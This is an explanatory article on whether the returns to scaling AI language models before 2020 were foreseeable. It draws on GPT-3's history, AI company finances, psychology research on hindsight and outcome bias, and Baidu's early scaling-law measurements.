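# Hindsight bias in judging the returns to scaling AI before 2020

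## What scaling achieved after 2020 and what is disputed about it

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, scaling means training a neural network with more parameters, data and computation while keeping the method much the same. Between 2018 and 2020, the company OpenAI made one text-predicting design more than a thousand times larger. The result, GPT-3, and ChatGPT, the chatbot that followed in 2022, persuaded much of the industry that scaling was worthwhile. Many people now find it obvious that companies should have spent far more on scaling before 2020, but this judgment may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to overstate how foreseeable an outcome was after seeing it. Whether anyone could have known at the time also matters for forecasts, because one argument for gradual AI progress assumes that markets do not leave large gains unexploited.

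### Neural networks, loss and prompts

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Programmers set them by training the network rather than by hand. They start with random values, run the network on examples, measure the error, and use an algorithm to adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The total arithmetic this takes is the training computation, which researchers often give in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

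A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss, a measure of its prediction error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens.

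In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a text. The text itself supplies the right answer, so developers can train on enormous amounts of text from the web without anyone labelling it by hand. Before 2020 the usual next step was fine-tuning, which means further training on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. GPT-3 became famous for performing tasks without fine-tuning. A user writes a few worked examples into the prompt (the text that the model receives), such as three English sentences with their French translations, then adds a fourth English sentence, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, calls this in-context learning. It describes performance as "few-shot" when the prompt contains several examples, typically 10 to 100,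 and "zero-shot" when it contains only an instruction. The paper leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

### From GPT-1 to ChatGPT

In June 2018, OpenAI published the first GPT, which had about 100 million parameters and 12 layers. It was a transformer, a type of network that dates from 2017. Google's BERT followed that October with roughly three times as many parameters, and its success set off what the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" towards larger language models. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. It could attempt some tasks without fine-tuning, but the results were mostly poor. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions.

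In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues) reported that loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computation grew. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as the largest earlier model of its kind, Microsoft's Turing-NLG. It used GPT-2's architecture with one modification. Training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (3.14 × 10^23 operations), compared with "tens" for GPT-2. Only outside estimates of the cost are available. Lambda, a company that rents out computing power, estimated $4.6 million in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, based on the cheapest cloud price of 2020. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen estimated about $5 million in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Both figures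 cover only the training run, not salaries or trial runs. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test material in the training data, but they decided that a second run would cost too much.

The gains were large but uneven. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 29.9% on the Natural Questions quiz, far above GPT-2 but below a fine-tuned Google model at 36.6%. On TriviaQA, another quiz, it scored 71.2%, beating fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, it scored between 34% and 40%, where guessing among the three possible answers yields 33%. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-2 had mostly lacked the ability to perform a task from a handful of examples. Participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more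 data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 that had been trained further to follow instructions and was available through a simple web page. In May 2022, Branwen had predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to such models. He later marked this as his most important wrong prediction, and added that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen the chatbot's success. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted in 2018 what GPT-3 would be able to do without expecting it to lead to a mass product.

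### Five meanings of "returns"

Much of the disagreement about whether scaling was worthwhile comes from people measuring different things, which may be model loss, abilities, revenue, profit or social value. A good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the next.

Loss followed the most regular trend. Brown and colleagues found that the curve of early 2020 continued for another hundredfold increase in computation with only slight deviation. The returns diminish, however, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each doubling of model or dataset size reduces loss by only a few percent. Branwen overstated the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 when he wrote that loss had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73. His GPT-2 figure is in bits (base-2 logarithms), while the formula behind his GPT-3 figure uses nats (natural logarithms), as the scaling-law papers do. In nats, GPT-2's loss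 was about 2.3, so the reduction was closer to a quarter.

The loss fell by a quarter as abilities made the jump described above, but the loss alone does not show which abilities to expect. In early 2020, some researchers observed that doubling model size had brought a gain of just 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then improved on the previous best LAMBADA result by 8 points with no examples in the prompt and by 18 with several.

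Revenue came later and grew fast. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei had led the GPT-3 research, reported $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 in its filing to go public. The figure for the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026).

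The figures for OpenAI's profits vary in quality. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports a loss of around $38.5 billion for 2025, based on audited documents that he says the Financial Times verified independently. TechSpot's headline figure is $21 billion, which equals spending of $34 billion minus revenue of $13 billion. The larger figure therefore probably includes items other than operating costs.

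For 2026 the OpenAI figures rest on press reports, several of them from unnamed sources:

- In the third quarter the company had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which summarises reports on a presentation to investors; the loss figure comes from an unnamed source. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for the quarterly loss. The lower number matches what OpenAI calls its "adjusted" margin, and adjusted results commonly leave out some costs, which may account for the gap.
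- OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, and expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027. This is from CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which passes on what unnamed people told The Information.
- In October the company gave its annual run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) as about $50 billion. That was some $20 billion below what investors had heard a month before, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026).

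Anthropic's accounts are better than OpenAI's, although they look worse at first. Its filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of this loss comes from a rise in the value of bonds that holders can convert into shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). When investors value the company more highly, these bonds become a larger liability, which increases the loss on paper. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, which is close to breaking even.

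Even now, the return to investors is partly unsettled. Much of it exists as valuations, which can change quickly. Khaleej Times reports that some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's worth from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The claim that scaling "turned out" to be hugely profitable is therefore still a forecast about 2027 and later.

Social value is what scaling is worth to everybody, minus the harm it does, and no company's accounts measure it. According to the same investor presentation, about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of those who use it each week, so subscription revenue doesn't include what the other users gain. In 2020, Brown and colleagues already listed disinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays as likely harmful uses of language models. Society could benefit overall while investors lose money, or the reverse.

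### The underinvestment argument

The claim that the world neglected scaling has this structure:

1. Scaling brought large returns after 2020.
2. Before 2020, companies and governments spent little on it.
3. People could have known about those returns at the time.
4. Therefore there was underinvestment in AI.

Underinvestment here means spending less than the expected returns justified *ex ante*, given what people knew or could have known before the outcome. A judgement that uses knowledge of the outcome is *ex post*. Whether there was underinvestment also depends on whose returns are counted. A private investor should count only the returns it can keep, whereas society should count all of them, so spending may have been about right for OpenAI's backers but too low for society as a whole.

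Premise 1 holds for loss, abilities and revenue, but remains open for profit. Premise 2 is broadly right, although spending was already rising. In April 2020, *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) put the cost of training a model of GPT-2's size at between $80,000 and $1.6 million, a small sum for a large technology company. But Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates, with wide error margins, that the cost of final training runs rose about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022. A run of GPT-3's magnitude also had a precedent. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero had used about half as much computation in 2017, by the estimate that Branwen cites, so the money and hardware existed but their owners were using them for other purposes.

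The whole argument depends on the remaining premise, premise 3, because only it connects what happened afterwards with what a sensible person should have done beforehand. The hindsight objection challenges this connection. According to Branwen, the early consensus on the GPT-3 paper was disappointment, but half a year later researchers were explaining that they had predicted the result all along, and by 2022 they were dismissing it as mere engineering. Branwen is a committed advocate of scaling and doesn't count how many people changed their minds, so this is an anecdote, but it fits what one would expect to see if hindsight bias were at work.

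Three positions on premise 3 are worth testing.

One view is that the returns to scaling were known but neglected. Some people did expect gains. The GPT-3 paper credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant language model would keep improving, and describes Ilya Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling such models. But all three worked on GPT-3, so their confidence doesn't show that anyone else neglected the returns. For that, others with money must have had the same grounds for confidence and not acted on them. Branwen says of Google and DeepMind in 2020 that they had the hardware, the budgets and the people but did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did. Their disbelief was neglect only if the evidence available to them should have changed their minds.

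One view is that the returns to scaling were unknown but could have been discovered cheaply, with a modest experiment rather than foresight. One result in the GPT-3 paper supports this. A 2.7-billion-parameter version of the model, given examples in the prompt, outperformed the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG on LAMBADA. Training that version took 1.5% of the computation used for the full model, or about $70,000 at Lambda's price. But the experimenter would have had to pick the right size. On the same test, examples in the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy by 10% and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%, so someone who spent a little less would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

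One view is that nobody could have known what scaling would achieve until someone built the model. Branwen, who followed the field closely, knew of no one who had predicted in numbers that these abilities would appear where they did. He himself had thought that the curves were starting to bend and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. However, Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size and saw fairly smooth improvement on most tasks, which is evidence against the idea that the largest one came without warning. They drew that curve with all eight results available, though, and an investor in 2018 would not have had any of them.

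## Hindsight bias and how to test for it

Anyone who asks today whether an investor in 2018 could have expected GPT-3 already knows that the bet came off. To measure what such knowledge does to a judgement, psychologists compare two groups of people. One group reads about a situation and gives the probability of a particular outcome. The other group reads the same account, learns that this outcome happened, and gives the probability it would have assigned without knowing. Hindsight bias is the gap between the two answers:

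hindsight bias = average probability given by people told the outcome − average probability given by people not told

If people who don't know the outcome give an event a 35% chance, and people who do know it say they would have given it 50%, the bias is 15 percentage points. In a second method, which Roese and Vohs call the memory design in *Hindsight Bias* (2012), the same people make a forecast beforehand and try to recall it afterwards. The bias is the recalled figure minus the original one. Neither method requires the true probability of the event, which nobody can establish for something that happens only once.

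### The first experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students 150-word accounts of four events: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and the cases of two psychotherapy patients. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group was not told which outcome had occurred. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as true. Three of these groups therefore read a false outcome, so the students' estimates could not rise merely because the real outcome fitted the evidence best.

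Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) contains 24 comparisons between students who had read that an outcome occurred and students who did not know the outcome. In all 24, the students who had read that the outcome occurred rated it as more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, students who did not know how one war had ended gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%.

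In this first experiment, Fischhoff did not tell anyone to disregard the outcome. In the second, he asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who had not been told the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither figure differed significantly from the 10.8 points in the first experiment. The third experiment most resembles the dispute about scaling, in which people who know about ChatGPT estimate what others could have expected without that knowledge.

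Fischhoff also asked the students to rate the relevance of each sentence of the account on a seven-point scale. Students who believed that the British had won gave an average rating of 5.78 to the sentence stating that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The average was 4.28 among those who had heard no outcome and 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Knowing the outcome changed which evidence looked important as well as how probable the outcome seemed. For the same reason, a reader today may see an early paper on larger neural networks as a clear sign that scaling would work.

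Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then studied real forecasts. In the first half of 1972 they asked students for the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China, such as his meeting Mao at least once, and of fifteen more for his visit to the Soviet Union. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their original figures. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, counted a student as biased if the recalled figures were more often too high than too low for events the student believed had happened. If memory errors were random, about half the students would meet that criterion. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the difference between the two is of borderline statistical significance.

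The effect was much weaker for events that the students believed had not happened. Only 57% erred in the expected direction, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

The students also forgot how often they had been surprised. They reported that about one in ten of the events they had originally given no chance had occurred. Yet hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who remember the past as less surprising than it was will see no reason to improve their forecasting.

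### How large and how reliable the effect is

These were small experiments on students, so the later evidence matters. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the probability people gave. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average gap of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations if the groups who do and don't know the outcome are the same size. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.39 means that roughly 65% of people who know an outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't.

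FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's original work and two failures. The successful attempt repeated his second experiment, using 890 participants. Researchers in one of the failed attempts, from 2025, concluded that the original is hard to replicate.

Hindsight bias is well supported across many studies, but it is modest on average and doesn't appear in every experiment. A shift of ten points could turn "quite possible" into "likely", but it would not normally turn "nearly hopeless" into "obvious". Someone who calls the returns to scaling obvious may be exaggerating somewhat and still be right that a careful person would have expected them. The bias is only a reason to check such a claim against evidence from the time.

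### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels, which people often run together when they say that they "knew it all along".

The lowest level is distorted memory ("I said it would happen"). A researcher can detect it by comparing what someone recalls with what that person wrote down, as Fischhoff and Beyth did. The next level is felt inevitability ("It had to happen"), the belief that no other outcome was possible given the circumstances. The third is felt foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), the belief that one could have predicted the event. Some experiments suggest that the three levels have different causes, but Roese and Vohs describe the evidence as sparse.

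The levels of hindsight bias need different checks. An old email can settle whether a researcher predicted GPT-3's abilities. Whether those abilities were bound to appear depends on how networks behave and on what would have happened with a different design or different training data, so an email can't settle it.

An outcome seems more inevitable when people find a simple causal explanation for it. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people accept many causes and possible effects when they look ahead, but reduce them to one cause and one effect when they look back. One such explanation, "They made the network bigger, so it got better," leaves out the choice of the transformer, the quality of the text, and the engineering needed to keep thousands of processors working on one model, any of which could have gone wrong.

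Self-esteem can also push hindsight bias in either direction. People tend to say that nobody could have foreseen a failure in something they controlled, while bystanders are more inclined to claim that they saw it coming. If this carries over to scaling, executives who passed up the chance to invest would probably understate how foreseeable the returns were, and commentators who had no money to invest would probably overstate it, so testimony from either group is weak evidence.

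### Outcome bias

People can also judge a decision unfairly without misjudging any probability. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision's quality by its outcome, even when the rater knows exactly what the decision maker knew.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed this with cases that stated the odds. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated the thinking behind this and similar decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision received an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success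 than after a failure. Each student saw both versions of every case, some way apart, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

The original study had only twenty participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, in which the outcome of a decision affected how people rated its quality.

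Baron and Hershey suggested that outcome bias could work partly through hindsight bias, with a bad result making the risk seem larger and the larger risk making the decision seem worse. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch compared this idea with the possibility that the two biases are independent, and favored independence. Correcting one may therefore leave the other in place. Suppose a critic accepts that, in 2018, scaling had only a one-in-five chance of working. That avoids hindsight bias, but the critic may still call the companies that declined to scale foolish simply because scaling worked. Whether they were foolish depends on the cost of scaling and the potential return at those odds.

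### Precautions and inventions

Courts regularly have to decide what somebody should have known, so experiments on legal judgements come closest to the question about scaling. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, used a case where a city could pay bridge tenders through the winter to protect a riverside property owner from flooding. One group of participants watched a slide show of a hearing held before the winter. A second group saw the same evidence presented as a trial after the flood. A third group also saw the trial, but at the end a judge cautioned them that it is hard to estimate how likely an event was once you know it happened.

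Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of participants judging before the flood thought the city should hire the tenders. Of those in the two trial groups, who judged after the flood on the same evidence, 56.9% said the city should have hired them and was negligent not to.

That 33-point difference is much larger than Fischhoff's ten points, but it is a change in the share of people who reach a yes-or-no verdict, while Fischhoff's is a change in estimated probability. If many people are close to the threshold between yes and no, a modest rise in the probability they have in mind can change many of their verdicts. The judgment that companies "should have invested more" is also a yes-or-no verdict and could be just as sensitive.

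Patent law offers a closer parallel to scaling than floods do, since a flood is a loss that someone failed to prevent and scaling was a gain that most companies failed to pursue. An inventor can obtain a patent only if the invention would not have been obvious, at the time, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Whoever decides this already knows that the invention works. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, ran the first experiments on such decisions and reported that hindsight distorted them more than he had anticipated and more than it distorts other legal judgements. This is the most relevant result for premise 3, because asking whether anyone could have known that a much larger language model would work is almost the same as asking whether it was obvious. However, a jury usually considers a single technical step, whereas the case for scaling in 2018 rested on many published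 results that one can still read.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a warning, but it does little. Fischhoff's students reduced the gap by less than two points when he asked them to ignore what they knew. The judge's caution in Kamin and Rachlinski's trial did not bring the verdicts closer to those of the hearing, and Mandel found that jury instructions naming the bias and warning against it did not help either. Neither the special legal tests for obviousness nor additional evidence about the invention's history solved the problem, according to the summary in 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006).

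Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more tightly, found no relation between expertise and bias. AI researchers may therefore show the bias too when they recall what their field believed.

The remedy with the best record is to make people explain how things could have turned out differently. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms, learned the correct diagnosis, and then estimated how likely it had seemed. Those who first had to give a reason for each of the competing diagnoses showed less bias, but still some. Asking for too many reasons can backfire, because people who have to produce ten find it hard and take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was plausible. Roese and Vohs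 therefore recommend two or three alternatives at most. For scaling, the alternatives might be that the gains level off at ten billion parameters, that good text runs out, or that loss keeps falling but useful abilities don't improve.

Mandel proposed splitting patent trials, so that jurors consider obviousness separately from the other issues, and having jurors write out reasons why the inventor might not have succeeded. 271 Patent Blog quotes him as saying that splitting the trial is the only known way to eliminate the bias. Splitting depends on keeping knowledge of the outcome from the people who judge, which is no longer possible for scaling because any competent jury of machine-learning researchers would already have heard of ChatGPT.

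### How much a success should change one's mind

A serious objection to all of this is that when something succeeds, it is often reasonable to conclude that success had been more likely than one thought. Fischhoff and Beyth made this point themselves with an urn that contains red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Somebody draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If that ball is blue, the estimated probability of drawing blue should rise above 50%, because the draw has revealed something about the urn. It rises to 57% if every proportion was equally likely at the start.

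Baron and Hershey give another reason to consider outcomes when judging other people's decisions, which is that an outside judge rarely knows everything the decision maker knew. If a project fails, the judge can fairly suspect that the decision maker had warning signs, and if it succeeds, that the decision maker had good grounds for confidence. They removed this justification in their experiment by giving the students all the relevant information, but nobody can give a judge all the relevant information about a research laboratory's decisions in 2018.

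A worked example shows how far such reasoning can go. Take two hypotheses about scaling. Under "foreseeable", the evidence available at the time, properly read, supported a 90% chance of success. Under "not foreseeable", it supported only a 30% chance. Before looking at the outcome, a historian considers the two equally likely. Then scaling succeeds, and Bayes' rule gives the new probability of "foreseeable":

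P(foreseeable | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

The historian should move from 50% to 75%. Success was three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so it multiplies the odds by three, from 1:1 to 3:1. A historian who starts with these numbers and ends at 95% because of the success alone has added 20 points of hindsight bias.

The answer depends on the inputs. If the historian had initially given "foreseeable" only a 20% chance of being right, the success would raise it to 43%. If success had been 60% likely under "not foreseeable", it would raise a 50% starting probability only to 60%. The historian also cannot simply multiply the odds again for each later success, because much of ChatGPT's success, for example, was to be expected once GPT-3 had worked. To get well past 75%, the historian needs another kind of evidence, such as documents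 that show what people knew and how they reasoned.

The 0.60 in the formula is the chance of success for somebody who did not know which hypothesis was right. That figure remains 60% after the success, and it is the one to use in judging whether such a person bet sensibly. The success is a good reason to give a similar project better odds next time, but using a higher number to judge the earlier decision would treat the decision maker as having already seen the result.

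### Four tests for the scaling case

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't prevent it, and nobody can forget the outcome, so it is most practical to rely as little as possible on present impressions. Four tests follow from the experiments and the arithmetic.

1. Date the information set. The information set is everything that a given person could have known on a given date. For a decision at the end of 2018, it excludes GPT-2, which came out in February 2019, and the scaling laws of January 2020. It must include the discouraging results of the time along with the encouraging ones, because people who know an outcome overrate the evidence that pointed to it.

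2. Use only recorded forecasts. An interview from 2023 about what somebody thought in 2018 is worth little if the great majority of Fischhoff and Beyth's students remembered too favourably after six months. Emails, published predictions, budgets and investment memoranda are better, provided that they carry a date. One should also collect them without regard to whether they proved right, since admirers are more likely to preserve the successful ones.

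3. Count failed bets that looked alike. Suppose that ten companies each back a different technology, and that each technology independently has a 30% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. A historian who waits to see which one wins, and then asks whether its success was foreseeable, would almost certainly have found a winner to ask about in any case, so the win is hardly evidence of foreseeability. What helps is the share of successes among all the bets for which the evidence looked similar beforehand.

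4. Ask how specific each forecast was. "Larger networks will do better" would probably have come true even in a world where scaling wasn't worth its cost, so its success does little to separate "foreseeable" from "not foreseeable". A forecast that names a size, a task, a score and a date is far more telling, because it could easily have been wrong. It also has to concern the return in question, whether that is loss, abilities or revenue.

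## What the evidence showed by the end of 2018

By the end of 2018, one public paper had directly measured how scaling affected a network's error. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, released by the Chinese search company Baidu in December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger portions of text, images and speech, and found that error kept falling along a regular curve. The other public evidence mostly agreed but was less systematic.

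### Earlier signs that scale helped

In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using increasingly large portions of a billion-word collection of text. Hestness and colleagues think the results look like a power law, in which multiplying the amount of data by a given number always divides the error by the same factor. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* groups this study with a 2007 study by Brants and colleagues as examples of curves that cross, where one method does worse than its rivals with little data but better with a lot. Neither study involved a large neural network, so both were evidence for collecting more text but not for building bigger networks.

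Two later studies did use deep networks. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that Dario Amodei and others built at Baidu, made fewer mistakes as its training data grew, again in line with a power law, although its size stayed fixed at 68 million parameters. In 2017, Sun and colleagues found that image classification also kept improving with more data, but they described the gain as logarithmic. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart over a short range. If ten times the data cuts an error rate from 40% to 32%, the next tenfold increase would cut it by another 8 points, to 24%, under a logarithmic law, or by another fifth, to 25.6%, under a power law. After five tenfold increases from the original 40%, the error rate would be zero under the logarithmic law and 13% under the power law.

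These studies varied the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that researchers had long recognised the benefit of more data, but that nobody could yet predict how much a larger model would change the error.

Language models were still growing. Jozefowicz and colleagues described large word-predicting networks in 2016, and Baidu used their design in its own experiments. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google built a model with more than 100 billion parameters using a "sparse" design, which uses only a small part of the network for each word. Brown and colleagues therefore claim a size record for GPT-3 only among non-sparse models. GPT-1 and the larger BERT followed in 2018, and BERT did better on language tasks. But BERT was also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, and two models are too few to plot a curve of performance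 against size.

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published in May 2018, charted the computation used in well-known training runs. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, it listed AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, so it was publicly known that a run of nearly GPT-3's magnitude had been done. This did not show that a language model would make good use of so much computation.

### Baidu's measurements

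The Baidu team tested leading networks in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field, it shuffled the training data and divided it into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, with the largest a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. For every portion, it searched for the network size that gave the best results, and scored all the networks on the same held-out examples. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

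The general form of the curve is

error = α × m^β + γ

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is the exponent, a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. The last term, γ, is a floor that more data cannot lower. There are two reasons to expect one. A network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. And some error is irreducible for any network, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

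Hestness and colleagues included an error floor, γ, in their fit only for translation networks of fixed size. When they let the networks grow with the data, as they did for all the language models, a power law without γ described the results. They confirmed on toy problems that an irreducible floor exists but did not reach one in any real application.

The exponents differed widely between fields. The last two columns of this table follow from the exponents by arithmetic, assuming no floor.

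| Task | What counts as error | Exponent | Cut in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | wrong labels | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | wrong tokens | −0.128 | 26% | 220 times |
| Predicting characters | loss | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting words | loss | −0.066 to −0.070 | 14–15% | 20,000–36,000 times |

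With an exponent of −0.07, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^−0.07, or 0.85, a cut of 15%. A hundred times the data multiplies it by 0.724, a cut of 28%. If the error has a floor, these percentages apply only to the part above it. For example, a loss of 3 nats, 1 of them irreducible, would fall to 1 + 2 × 0.724 = 2.45 nats with a hundred times the data, an overall cut of 18%.

Word prediction, the task behind GPT-3, had the worst returns in the table. The fields use different error measures, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. Theory had suggested an exponent of −0.5 or steeper. At −0.5, ten times the data would remove about two thirds of the error. Hestness and colleagues wrote that the small exponents meant language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. Someone who used these exponents to choose between fields in 2018 would have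 funded speech or images.

Better network designs did not change the slope. The team tried two different kinds of network on word prediction and got nearly identical exponents. Doubling the layers of one of them from two to four made its predictions about 1.5% worse at every data size without changing the slope. Changing the training algorithm for character prediction lowered the whole error curve by about 5% but did not steepen it. One could take this as an argument for scale, since a better design or algorithm gave a one-time improvement while adding data kept reducing the error. One could equally conclude that language modelling needed a new idea to steepen such a shallow slope, and the paper says the potential gains would be "immense" if anyone found out how to improve the exponent.

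"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" made moderate claims. It said that enlarging the data and the model "is likely to predictably improve the model's accuracy" in many real settings. It presented this as a lower-risk complement to the search for better designs, and suggested using the scaling curves to decide whether to collect more data and what hardware to build. It described the view that larger models trained on more data do better as widely believed, and added a way to calculate how much better.

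*Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a March blog review that took its title from the paper, at first described an "exponential path of improvement" from more data. A commenter objected that a power law is not exponential, and the reviewer agreed that extra data helps more when there is little of it than when there is a lot. KDnuggets' *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018) reposted the review in May, including its remark that the findings could affect company strategies. Hestness also presented the results at an industry conference organised by O'Reilly and Intel. The curves were therefore available to any investor who followed the field at the end of 2018.

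### The distance to GPT-3

Baidu trained its word models on between 0.1% and 40% of a collection of about a billion words. The largest portion was about 400 million words, 400 times the smallest. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 214 billion words at the 1.4 tokens per word that Kaplan and colleagues counted in similar text. That is more than 500 times Baidu's largest portion, so forecasting GPT-3 from Baidu's curve would have meant extending it by a larger factor than the 400-fold range Baidu had measured.

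Suppose an analyst in 2018 had done so anyway. An exponent of −0.066 means that 535 times as much data cuts the loss by 34%. The best network size in Baidu's experiments grew roughly as the 0.69th power of the data, so the network would have to be about 76 times as large. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the run would take about 40,000 times as much computation. The forecast of a 34% cut in loss could have failed in several ways.

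The curve might have levelled off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes and that a scaling law is therefore a local empirical model, which need not hold everywhere. A floor can also go undetected within the measured range. For example, a loss that starts at 5 nats and follows a pure power law with an exponent of −0.066 drops to 3.37 with 400 times the data. A curve with a floor of 1 nat and a steeper exponent of −0.088 passes through the same two points and differs from the first by less than 1% between them, so an experimenter could easily mistake one for the other. At GPT-3's amount of data, the pure power law gives 2.22 nats and the curve with a floor gives 2.37, so the floor removes about an eighth of the expected further gain. A gentle floor like this would have made the forecast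 slightly too optimistic, but only a more abrupt change would have ruined it.

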